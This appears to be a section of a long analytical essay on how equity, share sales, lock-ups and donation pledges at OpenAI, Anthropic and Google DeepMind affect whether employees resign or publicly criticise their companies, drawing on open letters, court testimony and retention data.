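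Altman's dismissal put a share sale by staff at risk. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a tender offer that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (2023) reported that three former employees who had planned to sell now expected no sale or a lower price. Thrive had not yet sent the money and was going ahead on the assumption that Altman would return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. The sale resumed after he returned, for up to $1 billion of stock and possibly more, according to The Information. If the 770 employees had sold all of that $1 billion themselves, they would have averaged about $1.3 million each.

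On the financial interpretation, staff signed to save the sale and the value of their equity, and some of them said as much. One employee conceded that Altman was not the best chief executive but said that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, which draws on Business Insider interviews. A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft "sort of a bluff". Microsoft had verbally promised to match everyone's pay, but some staff doubted that it would, according to Best of AI's summary of the same interviews.

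Staff may have signed the letter out of loyalty, because they admired Altman and thought the board had treated him badly. The newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that most of them had publicly declared their support for him on the Saturday night, before the letter. The share sale was already in doubt by then, so the timing is consistent with either loyalty or financial interest.

People who were there have given two further explanations. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said employees were afraid of what he might do to them if they opposed him, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner has an interest in that explanation, since the alternative is that the staff thought she was wrong. Others said they were trying to save the organisation. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026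 that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that she had found Altman untruthful but backed his return because the company might fall apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

Ilya Sutskever fits none of these explanations neatly. He helped to remove Altman, then signed the letter demanding his return. He testified in the same trial that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). By the time of his testimony, his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The same fraction of the company would have been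 worth roughly $700 million at the 2023 price. Someone trying to protect that sum would hardly have helped to dismiss the chief executive during a share sale. Signing the letter did protect his stake, but he would have had the same reason to sign if he cared only about OpenAI's work.

Comparing staff who had plenty to sell with staff who had nothing does little here to separate these motives, because almost everyone signed. Suppose 200 of the 770 could not have sold anything in the tender offer. Even if all 23 people who didn't sign belonged to that group, 177 of the 200 would still have signed. The sale alone therefore cannot explain the letter, though newer staff had unvested units that a collapse would have made worthless.

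The order in which people signed would be more informative. If those with the most to sell signed first and the rest followed under pressure, that would support the financial explanation. A secret ballot would have shown how many signed out of fear. The best test would have been for the board to guarantee the share sale at the same price without Altman. That would have removed the financial reason to sign without affecting staff who wanted Altman back. As far as is known, the board made no such offer.

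Whatever their motives, the signatories opposed the board and sided with their chief executive, the investors and Microsoft. Fortune (2023) reported that one of the investment firms helped draft the petition. The episode shows that employees with a great deal of equity can threaten to resign together, and succeed, when the outcome they want protects that equity.

### "A Right to Warn"

Seven months later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published "A Right to Warn", asking the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text and signatures in *OpenAI #8* (2024).

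| Signatories | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI staff | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI staff | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind staff | 1 | 0 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names, while five of the seven former employees gave theirs. This is consistent with unvested shares discouraging open criticism, since only current staff have any. But current staff may also worry about losing their salary or angering their manager, and four people are too few to conclude much from. The only current employee of any company who signed by name, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had no particular complaint about his employer.

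The signatories first asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements and threats to vested equity to suppress criticism about risk. OpenAI had largely conceded this twelve days earlier. Their last request was for companies to protect staff who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed, which was much harder for any company to accept. OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and did not adopt the last request.

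Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, called the letter "a serious error". He argued that the leaders of AI companies had always let staff voice fears of catastrophe, on the single condition that they kept company secrets. Mowshowitz doubted that this was the only condition. If Achiam was even roughly right, staff in 2024 already risked little by giving general warnings and much more by disclosing evidence. The signatories' public accusations gave few specifics, and Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points to their confidentiality agreements as a possible reason.

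### Twelve former employees go to court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In their brief, they accused OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). All twelve gave their names, and four of them (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright) had also signed "A Right to Warn".

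The twelve were clearly opposing OpenAI, which was preparing to restructure its commercial arm and was countersuing Musk. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a sworn declaration. Markov also told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

His expected loss from taking part was probably much smaller. Suppose he had $2 million in OpenAI equity, that a victory for Musk would halve its value, and that the brief raised Musk's chance of winning by one percentage point. The brief would then cost him $10,000 on average. He was also working at Anthropic by then, so he was criticising a competitor of his employer. Even so, the brief is good evidence that some people will publicly oppose a company in which they hold vested shares. None of the twelve had unvested OpenAI shares to forfeit, which was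 their main difference from the staff who stayed.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest of these letters, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

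*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's count of the split by company on the first evening. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate.

| Company | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

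The count does not separate named from anonymous signatories. At least one OpenAI employee appears under an online pseudonym, "roon", but only because the organisers preferred it to the real name he had given them. In 2024, by contrast, no serving OpenAI employee was willing to be named.

Signing had become much safer because the companies agreed with the letter. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and the signatories included Dario Amodei, four other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and head of safety. On 4 June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories addressed their request to the government and did not ask any company to slow down. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, thought many of them would not have signed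 a version containing the word "stop".

Anthropic's high signing rate is weak evidence that its staff felt free to dissent, because it was the company whose chief executive had signed and it attracts people who worry about AI. Signing also didn't clearly go against shareholders' interests. A slowdown that applied to every company might slow Anthropic's growth somewhat, but it could also protect its lead, and critics accuse both companies of inviting regulation for that reason.

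Achiam, who signed this letter, had confirmed in court two months earlier that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). He had criticised the first letter, which asked for something OpenAI had not granted, but signed this one, which OpenAI endorsed. He gave a reasonable argument against the first letter, though, and money may not have influenced him either time.

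Some signatories went further in personal statements published alongside the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave on their own, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the pace of AI pressures companies to cut corners on safety. Employees may find it easier to add a sharper comment to a letter their chief executive has signed.

In early 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* gives an early count of 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI. The government then punished Anthropic for its refusal,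 and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought the deal left room for surveillance of Americans. The signatories were about 1% of OpenAI's staff, whereas in 2023 its board had faced losing nearly the whole staff.

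### Serving staff who agreed with Coxon

When Coxon resigned from Anthropic, two senior colleagues who still worked there backed him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, the alignment lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing AI systems, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Nolan reported that Marks said he was speaking for himself and that companies kept building partly because of commercial pressure.

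These are startling things for employees to publish shortly before a stock-market listing. Neither man's shareholding is public, but senior staff at Anthropic probably had millions of dollars at stake. Their posts are evidence against the claim that wealth entirely prevents researchers from talking about danger.

Hubinger and Marks did not repeat Coxon's charge that both companies were acting irresponsibly. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Both men confirmed that the technology was dangerous and that nobody knew how to make it safe, which Anthropic's leaders also say. Neither accused the company of misconduct or called on colleagues to leave.

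The harsher accusations came from people who did not give their names. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI to Mills (2026), who reported them in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

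Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. The companies thus accepted much of the technical worry but not the charge against their executives, which is the part an employee might expect to be punished for. Anonymity protected the sources' shares as well as their jobs. It also makes the sources harder to assess, because some worked outside the two companies and nobody knows what any of them owned. Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the companies' staff, and "many employees" is the sources' own estimate.

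### Signing in a crowd and speaking alone

Staff who criticise their company together are safer than a lone critic because the company cannot easily dismiss them all. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and a 10% chance of losing her job if she criticises the company alone. Her expected loss is $300,000. If she signs the same criticism with 545 colleagues, the company would have to dismiss about a tenth of its staff to punish everyone. Her risk might then fall to 0.1%, which would reduce her expected loss to $3,000. These probabilities are invented, but the real ones must also differ greatly.

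An open letter protects its signatories only after enough people have joined, so the first to sign take the greatest risk. Anonymous signatures can reduce that risk, as can letting potential signatories see how many others agree. The staff who wrote to Google and OpenAI about the Pentagon said that pressure on them "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

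When nearly all staff sign a letter, refusing becomes the riskier choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI safety researcher, did not sign the 2023 letter. He agreed that the board should resign but wanted its replacement to be independent, and he said that colleagues pressed him to sign. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, shortly before equity worth nearly $1 million was due to vest. The company accused him of leaking information. He says the real reason was a memo on weak security that he had sent to the board, and that investigators also asked him about his conduct while Altman was out. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit papers, and he declined.

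A researcher who resigns alone barely affects the price of her vested shares, but if almost all her colleagues resign with her, those shares may become worthless. In 2023 this risk helped the signatories, because the board could end it by bringing Altman back. Staff who threatened a mass resignation to stop a profitable release would be risking their own savings, which signing the letters so far has not required.

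## What happened when AI staff could sell their shares

Each large share sale at an AI company is a rough test of whether staff keep quiet because they own shares they can't sell. If so, more of them should resign or speak out after selling than before. A sale should change little if unvested shares matter more.

Share sales are a rough test of whether wealth frees researchers to dissent, because companies tend to hold them when the company's value is rising, which also makes unvested shares worth more. Employees who sell then have more money to live on without the job, but would also lose more by resigning.

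### OpenAI's sales

CNBC reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank offered in late 2024 to buy about $1.5 billion of stock from OpenAI's staff, at a valuation of $157 billion. In the next sale, in October 2025, investors paid $6.6 billion at a valuation of $500 billion. About 600 people reportedly sold shares, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each.

Sellers therefore received an average of $11 million before tax. The 75 who sold up to the limit received $2.25 billion of the total, which leaves an average of about $8.3 million each for the others. Even $8.3 million would yield about $250,000 a year at 3%.

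Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell, so the sellers must have joined OpenAI by about October 2023. The company had 770 employees that November. Former staff made the eligible group somewhat larger, but most people who could sell probably did. In August 2026, news reports described another purchase, of roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff.

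If cash alone turned worried employees into public critics, a noticeable number of the 600 newly rich sellers should have spoken out. Even if only one seller in twenty was seriously worried, that would be 30 people. Zoë Hitzig resigned publicly four months after the October sale, but it is not known whether she had held shares long enough to sell any. Some sellers were probably among the 350 OpenAI employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" the following July, though the company endorsed that letter.

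This counts against the idea that money is enough to make people speak out. It is weaker evidence on whether money helps people who already want to speak out. OpenAI does not publish monthly departure figures, so quiet exits could have risen after the sale without outsiders noticing.

### Anthropic staff who kept their shares

Anthropic let its staff sell shares in early 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, and many reportedly chose not to. By May, investors valued the company at $965 billion, and at the listing price in November it was worth about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic issued many new shares in between, so each existing share gained less than the company as a whole. Even so, someone who kept $5 million of stock instead of selling it probably had more than $10 million by November.

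The people who kept their shares could have sold them for cash. They may have expected the price to rise or wanted to put off a tax bill. Whatever their reasons, they stayed exposed to bad news about Anthropic by choice, not because they were unable to sell.

### The listing and its release dates

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Anthropic had set the price of $83 on the Wednesday, which MarketWatch wrongly gives as the date of the debut.

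Anthropic had considered letting existing shareholders sell some shares in its IPO but making them wait longer than usual to sell the rest, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO, about 2% of the offering, for just under $2 billion. The announcement does not name the sellers, so it is unclear whether staff were among them.

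Most insiders have to wait for dates set out in the prospectus. MarketWatch lists the maximum number of shares that each date releases.

| Date | Shares released | Value at $83 | Who can sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $26 billion | Non-founder directors and officers, current and former staff, consultants |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion | Apparently other shareholders |
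| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion | Apparently other shareholders |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion | Apparently other shareholders |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion | Apparently other shareholders |
| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion | Includes non-founder employees |

After that, more shares unlock roughly every two weeks following each earnings report, until none remain locked. Together, the releases in the table cover only about a fifth of the 15.5 billion shares under lock-up. That total includes shares people could still receive from options and restricted stock units.

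The four releases from December to February may not apply to staff, which matters for any before-and-after comparison. EconoTimes describes them as covering "other restricted shares", separately from the first-day allowance for employees. That fits Fore's account, in which non-founder employees can next sell after the first day when the annual results are released.

The imaginary researcher with 72,000 vested shares could sell 7,200 on the first day. Another 35% of employees' stock is released after the annual results, so she could then sell 25,200 more, for about $2.1 million at the offer price. More than half of her vested shares would still be locked.

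Nobody outside the company knows how many employees sold on the first day. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, and staff would have accounted for little more than a third of the trading even if they had sold their entire allowance. An employee who sold 7,200 shares at the opening price of $111.50 would have received about $167,000 more than one who sold the same number at the second day's close.

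Employees who wait longer to sell their shares risk losing more. Shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, hurting staff who had kept theirs, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

### Did hard-to-sell shares keep people at Anthropic?

The AI researcher Liangchen Luo has argued that few people left Anthropic to found companies because its shares were hard to sell. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, endorsed the claim. If they are right, the listing should lead many people to leave and start companies, and perhaps also free some to criticise Anthropic.

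Selling shares could plausibly make it easier for staff to start a company, because founders may go months without a salary, which is harder with savings in shares they cannot sell than with money in the bank.

Well-known researchers can raise money from investors instead of selling shares. David Silver left Google DeepMind after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI years before OpenAI held billion-dollar share sales. Difficulty selling shares probably matters more to a less famous researcher who would have to live on savings while looking for investors.

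Comparisons between companies give mixed results. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta can sell their shares as soon as they vest, OpenAI has occasionally let staff sell, and Anthropic's staff could sell very little until recently. The venture-capital firm SignalFire measured how many people hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still at the same company two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, calculated how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left.

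| Company | How easily staff could sell | Still there after two years | Hired for each departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Very little before 2025 | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | Occasional sales | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | Freely | 64% | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Freely | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

In Zeki's figures, the companies whose shares were hardest to sell lost the fewest people for each person they hired, as Luo's claim would predict. SignalFire's figures are inconsistent with the claim, because DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic, and many more than OpenAI, even though DeepMind's staff could sell their shares.

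DeepMind's history is also hard to explain this way. It hired about 12 people for every departure in 2023 but only about two by 2026, according to Nolan, yet its staff could sell their shares just as easily in both years. Current and former employees cited frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, cash-heavy offers from rivals, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies listed. So some people gave up sellable shares for ones they could not sell, presumably because they expected the new shares to gain more.

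### Growth, mission and rising value

Zeki's figures can make a fast-growing company look unusually good at keeping people, because hiring raises the ratio even if the same number leave. Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% a year at OpenAI since 2022. If both grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. This partial adjustment for growth reduces the gap from fourfold to threefold.

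Many of Anthropic's staff are also new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If so, roughly half the staff joined in 2026. People who have just taken a job rarely leave to found a company, whether or not they can sell their shares.

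SignalFire avoids this problem by following people for two years, but its figures rest on small numbers. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's short histories and small headcounts make retention hard to assess. If Anthropic hired 150 people in the period SignalFire studied, its retention lead would be only three people over DeepMind, but about 20 over OpenAI.

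Keeping 80% of recruits for two years means losing about 11% a year. That is low for an AI company but ordinary by the standards of large technology firms, where about 9% of engineers leave each year, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). The figures cover different years, but they give little reason to think that Anthropic's staff found it unusually hard to leave.

Another explanation is that people stay at Anthropic because they believe in its mission or like working there. In 2025 Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's huge offers to AI researchers and said his employees were staying anyway, OODA Loop reported. Meta was offering shares that staff could sell, and anyone who accepted would have kept their vested Anthropic shares. If staff had been staying mainly because they lacked cash, Meta's offers would have let them leave. Amodei has an interest in presenting his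 staff as loyal, but the retention figures broadly support him.

Fortune (2025) also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Liking Anthropic's mission would explain this, as would hoping to get rich. Luo's claim would explain why few people left Anthropic, but not why so many joined.

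The expectation that shares will rise fits the evidence at least as well as commitment to the mission does. Staff who turned down the chance to sell at a $350 billion valuation apparently thought their shares would soon be worth more. Anyone who expected that also had a good reason to stay until the next batch vested. The two motives are hard to tell apart while the price keeps climbing, because both give people a reason to stay. A long fall in the price would distinguish them, since people who stay for the mission should stay through it.

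The lack of a market for the shares seems to have mattered less than what staff expected them to be worth, though Luo may still be right about some people.

### A $1.5 billion package and a shorter wait

Even a very large unvested award does not always keep someone at a company. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, a package that could be worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that description. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta that October, and has since left.

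The terms on which he joined are not public. If someone did have $1.5 billion vesting evenly over six years and left after one, she would keep $250 million and give up $1.25 billion. Ignoring any other savings, the natural logarithm of her wealth would fall by 1.79, close to the drop Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. But hardly anyone would call the two losses equally painful. Kokotajlo's family would have had about $300,000 left. A person with $250 million may already have all the money she wants, and if so, she would have no financial reason to stay for the rest.

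Tulloch's exit therefore fits the freedom claim better than the handcuffs claim, but it is evidence only about leaving. A new employer or his own company might also have made up for whatever he forfeited.

OpenAI, by contrast, made its shares easier to keep by abolishing its vesting cliff. By the start of 2026, it was paying staff more in stock than its competitors and had sped up vesting for new employees to fend off recruiters, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

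Ending the cliff only slightly reduces what a dissenter gives up by leaving early. A new recruit with a $2 million grant over four years who resigns in protest after four months, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, keeps about $167,000 instead of nothing. She still gives up more than $1.8 million. If OpenAI also applies the two-year holding rule from its 2025 sale to her shares, she can't sell the few she kept until well after she resigns.

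Abolishing the cliff should have a clearer effect on when people leave. A six-month cliff should make some resignations bunch just after six months, and without it they should be spread more evenly. The change came in December 2025, so comparing people hired before and after it could soon test this.

### Public resignations and sale dates

Judging only by the dates, OpenAI's share sales seem to have set off public dissent. The sale that Sam Altman's dismissal had delayed was complete by mid-February 2024, the *New York Times* reported. William Saunders resigned that month, Kokotajlo in April and Jan Leike in May. Hitzig resigned four months after the October 2025 sale.

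The known facts about their finances do not support this reading. Kokotajlo's unsold equity still made up about 85% of his family's net worth, so he had not become rich in cash. Saunders signed the exit agreement to keep the right to sell his equity. The 2024 resignations also followed the fight over Altman's dismissal, which gave safety researchers other reasons to leave. The late 2024 sale was larger than the one before it, but none of the researchers discussed earlier resigned publicly in the year after it.

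Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, around the time of the company's share sale, but it is not publicly known whether he sold any. Coxon left about two months before both the listing and his own vesting date, though someone guided by money would have waited.

The dates of share sales and resignations can prove little about whether the two are linked. OpenAI's staff had four share sales between February 2024 and November 2026. If a resignation counts as following a sale when it comes in the same month or the next four, 19 of the period's 34 months qualify. A resignation on a random date would therefore count as following a sale more often than not.

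Saunders, Kokotajlo, Leike and Hitzig all resigned in those months. If the resignations were unconnected, the chance of all four doing so would be about one in ten. But the three in 2024 came close together, after the same upheaval, and two of those men had worked on the same team. If those three count as one event and Hitzig's resignation as another, the chance of both falling in those months is nearly one in three. The five-month period is also arbitrary, and a four-month period would exclude Hitzig.

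### What the release dates could reveal

Anthropic's listing offers a better test than any of these sales, because the same published timetable applies to thousands of people. The most important date for staff is the release of locked shares after the annual results, probably in early 2027. If locked shares were keeping people from leaving, departures should rise after that date.

A rise in departures after staff could sell their shares would be ambiguous on its own, since some people will have postponed exits they had already planned. Suppose ten researchers normally leave each month, but only four a month leave in the three months before they can sell, and 16 a month leave in the three months after. Monthly departures quadruple, but the six-month total is 60, the same as at the normal rate. If 16 a month kept leaving for a year, that would suggest the money had changed people's minds about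 leaving.

The releases from December to February could serve as a check. If they are for other shareholders, they may push the price down but will not give employees any cash. A jump in resignations after those dates would then point to the falling price or other news, not to new freedom to sell.

Vesting could make it hard to tell whether employees leave because they can sell, since many of Anthropic's restricted stock units may vest in the same months as the releases. Comparing early employees with recent recruits would help, because early employees hold most of the shares that the releases will free, while someone hired in mid-2026 has little to sell. If departures rose equally in both groups, the ability to sell would be an unlikely cause.

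The share price will matter too. If it fell by half, a researcher with $3 million in unvested shares would give up only $1.5 million by resigning. More people might then leave because they would forfeit less, even as their savings shrank.

One could test Luo's claim by comparing the number of companies that former Anthropic staff found in the year or two after they can sell their shares with the number that OpenAI's staff founded after October 2025. Studies of earlier listings counted departures over three years, so a small number of departures in spring 2027 would not be enough to judge the claim. OpenAI's planned listing could provide another comparison, with staff who have already had several chances to sell.

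People who have already left Anthropic may be the most informative group on dissent, since they have no unvested Anthropic shares to lose. If more of them criticise the company after the releases let them sell, being unable to sell had probably kept some of them quiet.

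## Independent work paid for with AI company wealth

Researchers who can sell or donate their shares can pay for outside scrutiny of AI companies. They might live on their savings and do the work themselves, start an organisation, or give to an existing one.

Living on savings is the least expensive way to do independent work. Suppose the imaginary researcher sold a tenth of her vested shares for $600,000 on Anthropic's first day of trading and paid 40% in tax. The remaining $360,000 would support her for more than two years at $150,000 a year, and she could publish whatever she found without asking donors for money. People who do this have no reason to report it, so nobody knows how common it is.

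### Organisations that former staff started

Starting an organisation costs far more. After leaving OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo started the AI Futures Project, a non-profit best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI matches and then exceeds human abilities. In 2025 the non-profit was seeking between $1.9 million and $4.7 million to make up to five job offers and keep working until the end of 2026, according to its page on the fundraising website Manifund (*AI Futures Project*, 2025). Kokotajlo's vested OpenAI equity was worth about $1.7 million when he left, less than the lower sum, though it would have grown if he kept it.

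Money from other people covered most of the funding gap. By September 2025, the AI Futures Project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's future, and $3.05 million from private donors it did not name. It now describes its main supporters as that fund and one major individual donor. Neither account mentions Kokotajlo's equity.

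Some of the unnamed donors may work at AI companies. One named donor, Neel Nanda, works at Google DeepMind and made what he called "a token donation". His reasons for optimism about the project included Kokotajlo's reputation as a whistleblower who had tried to give up a large sum. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity may therefore have helped him raise money from others.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund draws mostly on the fortune of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. How much of the fund's money came from Anthropic shares is not public, but any money that did was earned by investing in the company rather than by doing research there.

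Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, also depends on money from an early Anthropic investor. Its *Our funding* page lists $8.5 million from Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient Giving is the philanthropic organisation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, is a clearer case of AI staff paying for scrutiny. Miles Brundage started it after leaving OpenAI, where he had advised on preparing for highly capable AI. Fortune reported in January 2026 that it had raised $7.5 million and that its donors included current and former employees of leading AI companies, but no executives. The share of the money that came from these employees is not public.

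### What Anthropic's staff and founders have pledged

According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half of Anthropic's employees take part in a share-donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Its job advertisements in 2022 offered the three-for-one match on up to half of an employee's grant. Employees hired since 2025 can reportedly have only up to a quarter of their grant matched.

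These terms greatly affect how much charities receive. With the match, charities would get $20 million from an early employee who gave half of a $10 million grant, and $1 million from a recent recruit who gave a quarter of a $2 million grant.

TechCrunch estimated that, at a share price of $95, staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would attract $53 billion in matching shares. Based on those two figures, roughly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-for-one match. Other shareholders bear the cost, which Weinberg discusses in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

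The table converts Anthropic's main charitable commitments to the offer price of $83.

| Commitment | Approximate value at $83 | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | Most shares locked until spring 2027 |
| Company match | $46 billion | Depends on the staff's gifts |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding; lock-up of up to a year |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Company owns the fund; no timetable for gifts |

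The staff pledges equal about 9% of the $232.5 billion in awards that employees held at the listing, so even generous employees will probably keep most of their stake in the company.

Matching can also make it more expensive to resign. Suppose a researcher has $3 million in unvested shares and plans to give away half, which her company will match three to one. If she stays until the shares vest, she keeps $1.5 million and charities receive $6 million. If she resigns first, she forfeits the shares and the match, so neither she nor the charities get any of that money. Even someone who cares little about her own wealth may feel bound to stay because of what the charities would lose.

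The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity. Anthropic describes these pledges in its registration statement as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports, and the founders have not settled who will receive the money or when. After giving 80% away, they would still have about $28 billion between them, or $4 billion each. They would also keep their say over the company. Sataua (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder needs to retain only 2% of the ordinary shares held at the listing to help decide how the controlling votes are cast.

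### OpenAI's delayed donation round

OpenAI's staff needed the company's permission to donate or sell their shares. In November 2025 the company again allowed current and former employees to give eligible equity to charity. About 18 months earlier, it had first told them to expect a donation round, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Some employees' six-figure grants from 2019 could now provide millions of dollars for charity.

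Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reported that when the donation round opened, staff had only a short time to decide how much to give, and that OpenAI advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser. During the wait, a researcher who wanted to support one of OpenAI's critics could still have sold shares in a tender offer and given the cash, though she would usually have owed tax on the sale.

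Some of the roughly 75 people who sold the maximum of $30 million in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Money in these accounts can go only to charity. The donor can claim a tax deduction immediately and recommend recipients later, with no deadline, so the money may not reach a working organisation for years.

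### How much will pay for scrutiny

No public breakdown shows how much of this money AI staff intend to give to safety research, AI model evaluation, journalism or whistleblower support. The Information reported that philanthropies were already talking to potential donors at AI companies. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, so they may favour causes that other donors overlook, including wild animal welfare.

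AI safety is another of the movement's main causes, but grants for it don't necessarily fund scrutiny of AI companies. A donor might list under "AI safety" both a grant to make models follow instructions more reliably, which may help Anthropic build a better product, and a grant to check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, which could embarrass it.

Anthropic's own announced gifts are mostly for other purposes. They include $150 million for placing early-career workers at non-profits, $50 million for charities around San Francisco, and $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs. The jobs funding could produce findings that Anthropic dislikes, but they would be more about the economy than about the company's conduct.

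Still, scrutiny costs little compared with the sums on offer. The largest budget the AI Futures Project sought in 2025 was less than one four-thousandth of the staff pledges. If 1% of the pledges and their match went to outside evaluators and journalists, those groups would receive more than $600 million.

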